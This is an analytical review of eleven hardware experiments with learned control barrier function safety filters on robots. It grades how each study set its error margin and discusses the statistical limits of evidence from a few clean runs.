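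The truck's allowance had two numbers to tune, one more than a fixed margin has. A fixed margin also can't fail because a network is late or a fit is bad, although it can still be too small.

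## How often did reported safety rest on tuned margins?

In three of eleven hardware studies with learned dynamics, the robot's safety depended on a tuned margin. Three others gave no figure for the error left after learning, one calculated a bound after the run, and four had a statistical bound whose assumptions nobody had checked for the robot. None of the eleven had a verified bound. Grading the doubtful cases differently could change the number of studies that depended on a tuned margin to as few as one or as many as seven.

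### Which studies count

A study counts if the researchers ran a physical robot with a barrier filter, the filter included a term learned from the motion of a real or simulated robot, and people specified the barrier function h rather than learning it from data. Each paper gets one row, even if it reports tests of several versions of a filter.

This rule excludes simulation studies, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, and studies with a learned h, such as *Gaussian Control Barrier Functions* (2022), in which a Crazyflie quadrotor built its safe set from data while exploring a room. It also excludes *LBA-CBF*, which estimates only two numbers.

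In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) flew a quadrotor and used a Gaussian process to learn the unknown force on it, with a 95 per cent interval at each state. In one flight the quadrotor started with a conservative model and gradually enlarged its safe set as data came in. The experiment is not in the table because it used Hamilton–Jacobi reachability rather than a barrier condition.

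This count covers only the eleven studies found, and they are far from independent. At least five share an author, Aaron Ames of Caltech; two more come from Pan and colleagues, and another two took place in the Robotarium. The proportions could be quite different in a larger sample.

| Robot and study | Error term in the filter | Origin of its size | Grade | Runs with the learned filter | Violations after learning |
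|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segway, first study by Taylor and colleagues | None | – | None | 1 plotted | None in that run |
| Brushbot, Ohnishi and colleagues | None | – | None | 1 drive to the centre, 6 more after pushes | None reported, but several during learning |
| Quadrotor, first wind flights by Pan and colleagues | None | – | None | 10 per version | h below zero 16 to 35 per cent of the time in the windiest parts |
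| Seven wheeled robots, Emam and colleagues | Interval of two standard deviations either side | Gaussian process, with a factor picked by the user | Tuned margin | 42 manoeuvres in one session | None |
| AMBER-3M, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues | None, but 1 cm of spare stone on each side | Judgement | Tuned margin | Not stated | Up to 1.9 cm |
| Hopper, Compton and colleagues | Learned reserve δ | Simulated hoppers and a lopsided training penalty | Tuned margin | 1 | None |
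| Segway, second study by Taylor and colleagues | None | Largest error in the final run's log, used only for analysis | After-the-fact bound | 1 | Not stated |
| Car on Mars-like ground, Fan and colleagues | Learned spread | Network fitted during the drive | Statistical bound, unchecked | 1 illustrated | None reported |
| Drone, Cosner and colleagues | Learned spread | Network fitted to two minutes of flight | Statistical bound, unchecked | At least 50 drops, and 14 plotted with a load | None reported |
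| Humanoid, Yang and colleagues | Learned spread and a stricter condition on the average | Six minutes of walking and a probability formula | Statistical bound, unchecked | Not stated | No contact reported |
| Quadrotor, second wind flights by Pan and colleagues | Conformal limit D | 90 per cent limit on recent errors | Statistical bound, unchecked | 5 per version | All four versions, 0.4 to 1.4 per cent of the time |

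"None reported" is weaker than "none", because some papers give no violation count.

Experiments with better grades did not have fewer violations. The quadrotor with a conformal limit crossed its boundary, while the first Segway, which had no error limit, stayed inside its boundary in the one plotted run. The tasks were too different to show which kind of limit is better.

### The doubtful cases

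The experiment with wheeled robots in the Robotarium is the easiest to classify differently. Its factor of 2 corresponds to about 95 per cent coverage, so anyone who trusts the kernel settings could call it a statistical assumption rather than a tuned number.

The 95 per cent in that reading applies to only one error at one state. Each pair of robots has four uncertain numbers, and if their errors are independent, all four are inside their intervals only 83 per cent of the time. The intervals were still wide enough in the experiment, but the 95 per cent does not explain why.

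AMBER-3M counts here as having a tuned margin because Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues used wider stones specifically to allow for the uncertainty that remained after learning. It could also count as having no margin, because the spare centimetre was in the stones and not in the filter. They interpret the 7.3-centimetre fall in the worst violation as a measure of how much learning had reduced the projected disturbance. By that logic, the stones needed to be 11.8 centimetres wide to cover the remaining 1.9 centimetres, but they were only 10 centimetres wide.

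A strict reader could also reclassify all four statistical bounds as tuned margins, since each depends on doubtful assumptions or on a number the researchers picked to get safe behaviour.

| Reading | None | Tuned | After the fact | Statistical | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main table | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Robotarium counts as statistical | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Robotarium counts as statistical and AMBER-3M as none | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
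| All four statistical bounds count as tuned | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hopper study counts as relying on a tuned margin in every row because Compton and colleagues attach no probability to the learned reserve. One could argue that the study doesn't belong in the count, since its training data came only from simulation. Without it, the third row would have no tuned margins among ten studies.

The strict reading is probably too harsh on the second wind flights, because Pan and colleagues checked the coverage of their conformal limits in simulation, where they knew the true residual. Of the twelve coverage figures they report for the type of limit they later flew, eight were above the 60 per cent target and four were between 57 and 59 per cent. A margin picked by eye has no such record. But the simulated forces were smooth and the simulated state measurements apparently had no noise, so these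 figures are weak evidence of coverage for a 38-gram quadrotor flying in front of three fans.

None of these changes affects the last column.

### Numbers set by hand

The grades cover only the error limit. All of these filters, including those with a statistical bound, also depend on other numbers that somebody picked.

| Quantity | Examples | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the barrier condition | All eleven studies | How far a given error pushes the robot past the boundary |
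| Trust weight | 0 for three episodes and then 1 on the first Segway | How much of the learned filter's command reaches the motors |
| Coverage level or interval factor | 90 per cent in the second wind flights, a factor of 2 in the Robotarium | The width of the error allowance |
| Spare distance | 1 cm on each side of AMBER-3M's stones, 0.38 m around the humanoid's centre of mass | How large a violation can get before it does harm |
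| Memory | 1 second of errors and 60 seconds of training data in the second wind flights | How quickly old conditions drop out |
| Starting allowance | A wide preset interval in the Robotarium, zero in the pseudocode of *Neural Barriers* | How cautious the filter is before it has data |
| Penalty on underestimates | The hopper's training | How far the learned reserve leans towards caution |

The gain deserves the most attention because it is easy to overlook. With a perfect model and strong enough motors, any positive gain keeps the robot in the safe set, so it looks like a matter of taste. With model error, it decides how much the error matters. Take a cart that accepts acceleration commands, with both gains of the higher-order condition equal to k. If an unexpected push towards the wall has size e and the filter doesn't allow for it, the cart comes to rest where

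h = −e/k²

A push of 1 metre per second squared therefore leaves the cart 25 centimetres over the line when k is 2, and 11 centimetres over when k is 3. Pan and colleagues made this change in gains between their first and second sets of simulations, which would have more than halved the effect of such a push even with no improvement in the learned model.

The same arithmetic applies to an error limit. If the filter reserves 1 metre per second squared of acceleration for errors, the cart stops 25 centimetres short of the line with the lower gains and 11 centimetres short with the higher ones. Even if the reserved acceleration comes from a statistical argument, the distance also depends on gains that someone chose.

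Padding around obstacles makes the evidence harder to interpret. The humanoid's probability formula limits the chance that h falls below zero, but Yang and colleagues counted a run as successful if the robot avoided contact. If the preset distances left any space between the robot's body and the obstacle, h could have fallen below zero without contact, and the formula could have failed in a run that counted as a success.

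Setting a number by hand is reasonable, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and that can't be determined from data. It becomes a problem when experimenters adjust the number until the robot behaves well and then present the original probability as if it still described the result.

The papers report many of these numbers without explanation, so a reader can't tell whether the researchers kept their first value or tried many.

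### What a few clean runs can show

Suppose a filter fails in a fraction p of all runs, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with n clean runs, at 95 per cent confidence, is the p for which this probability equals 5 per cent:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as |
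|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 42 | 7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Five runs without a failure are enough to reject a failure rate of one half, which would produce that result only 3 per cent of the time. A filter that fails in one run out of three would still succeed five times in a row 13 per cent of the time, so five runs can't rule out that rate.

The first Segway study and the hopper study each have only one run with the learned filter, so the formula rules out almost nothing. These runs do show that the method can work on a real machine, which was presumably their purpose.

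Cosner and colleagues' drone has a much better record, with at least 50 drops per filter. If no drop had a violation, the failure rate is at most about 6 per cent. But their plot shows the average and one standard deviation, which could hide an occasional violation, so it isn't clear that this bound applies.

It doesn't apply to the second wind flights, where at least one of the five flights with each learned version crossed the boundary. Pan and colleagues don't report the exact numbers. If only one of five did, the one-sided 95 per cent confidence limits on the violation rate would be 1 and 66 per cent.

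The other weak point is that the trials were not independent. All 42 safe manoeuvres in the Robotarium took place in one half-hour session, with the same robots on the same floor. If the floor were dusty one day in five and the robots slipped badly on those days, 42 manoeuvres on a dust-free day would not reveal it, because the sample size for that risk is one day.

*ORN-CBF*, which used a learned barrier, ran ten hardware experiments per method and placed the obstacles at random each time. Ten runs on different layouts are better evidence about a new layout than ten repeats of the same course, although the formula gives 26 per cent for both if all ten runs succeed.

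Repeated tuning further inflates reported safety. Suppose an engineer tries up to six settings, each of which fails in 30 per cent of runs, and keeps the first to complete five runs without a failure. Each setting has a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of passing, and the chance that at least one of the six passes is 67 per cent. The engineer could then report five clean runs for a filter that still fails 30 per cent of the time. Those runs count as evidence of safety only if the engineer does them after choosing the setting.

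The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats each run as a pass or a failure and ignores how close the robot came to failing. In the truck experiments by Alan and colleagues, each setting had only three runs, so by the formula a setting with no failures could still have a failure rate of 63 per cent. But across all nine settings, each extra metre of following distance raised the lowest h by about a metre. This regularity makes it unlikely that a setting with several metres to spare would fail in the same braking manoeuvre. Values of h from each run are therefore much more informative than a count of successes, but few of the eleven studies report them.

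### What researchers say about unchecked assumptions

Several researchers have described the problem in their own papers. In the second Segway study, Taylor and colleagues note that many methods derive statistical guarantees from assumptions about how well the learning works. They write that learning may fall short in practice because the robot meets states unlike those in its data, the model is too simple, or the training doesn't find the best fit.

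Some methods guarantee safety if the robot follows its velocity commands accurately enough. Compton and colleagues say that this accuracy is hard to certify, and that in practice people choose the terms in the filter conservatively "to achieve safety empirically," which is close to tuning a margin.

Their paper also includes a theorem that gives conditions for a better-supported number. Suppose the robot's velocity error shrinks at a rate faster than k until it is at most e. For a distance barrier, requiring the predicted h' to be higher by a constant e is then enough, as long as the robot starts with a small enough velocity error for its distance. For instance, if a hopper's error settled within 0.1 metres per second, a reserve of 0.1 metres per second would be enough. Someone would have to establish both the rate and e for the physical hopper across its whole range of motion. Compton and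 colleagues say this isn't easy but that the values can be estimated in practice.

Pan and colleagues criticise earlier adaptive filters, including the one in the first Segway study, for having no provable guarantee when the model is wrong. They consider robust filters that assume a known error limit too conservative. Their own guarantee depends on smoothness limits that they didn't measure for the wind they flew in.

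Learned barriers have the same gap. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* describes its hardware results as empirical support and says that a formal statement would require verifying the barrier condition.

These remarks come from people who each had a method to recommend, and so some reason to emphasise the weaknesses of other approaches, rather than from a systematic review. Still, they match the count on the main point, that a theorem about a filter and a demonstration on a robot usually rest on different assumptions.

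### Can a tuned margin be good enough?

A tuned margin can be a sound basis for safety if it is tested widely enough. Engineers have long used safety factors that come partly from experience, and a robot with a well-tested tuned margin may be safer than one with an elegant theoretical bound and a single successful run.

Testing the complete robot has one clear advantage over a theorem, which is that it includes problems outside the model, such as a late radio message, a loose wheel or a bug in the solver, whether or not anyone thought of them. A verified bound on the model error covers only errors in the model. In the Robotarium, network delays contributed to the violations with the nominal filter, and a perfect bound on wheel slip would not have covered those delays.

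This amount of testing is large but not unreasonable. At the pace of the Robotarium experiment, 299 manoeuvres would take about three and a half hours, and 2,995 would take about 36 hours. For the quadrotor in wind, 299 flights of 150 seconds would take 12 and a half hours of flying time, plus the time for many battery changes. A biped that needs someone to catch it would be much slower to test, and a full-size truck would be more expensive.

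The tests also have to match how people will use the robot. Testing a margin at one speed on one floor validates it only for that speed and floor. After a change of tyres, payload or network, the old runs are weaker evidence, because nobody knows how much of the margin the change has used up. A bound with checked assumptions is easier to reassess, because an engineer can see which assumptions the change affects.

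Filters that keep learning are harder to test. Cosner and colleagues trained their drone's network once, so all their trials tested the same filter. The quadrotor in the second set of wind flights received a new network up to twice a second, or as many as 300 in one flight, so no single network flew long enough to build up a safety record. Researchers can instead test the whole procedure for learning and updating, but that takes many flights in different winds.
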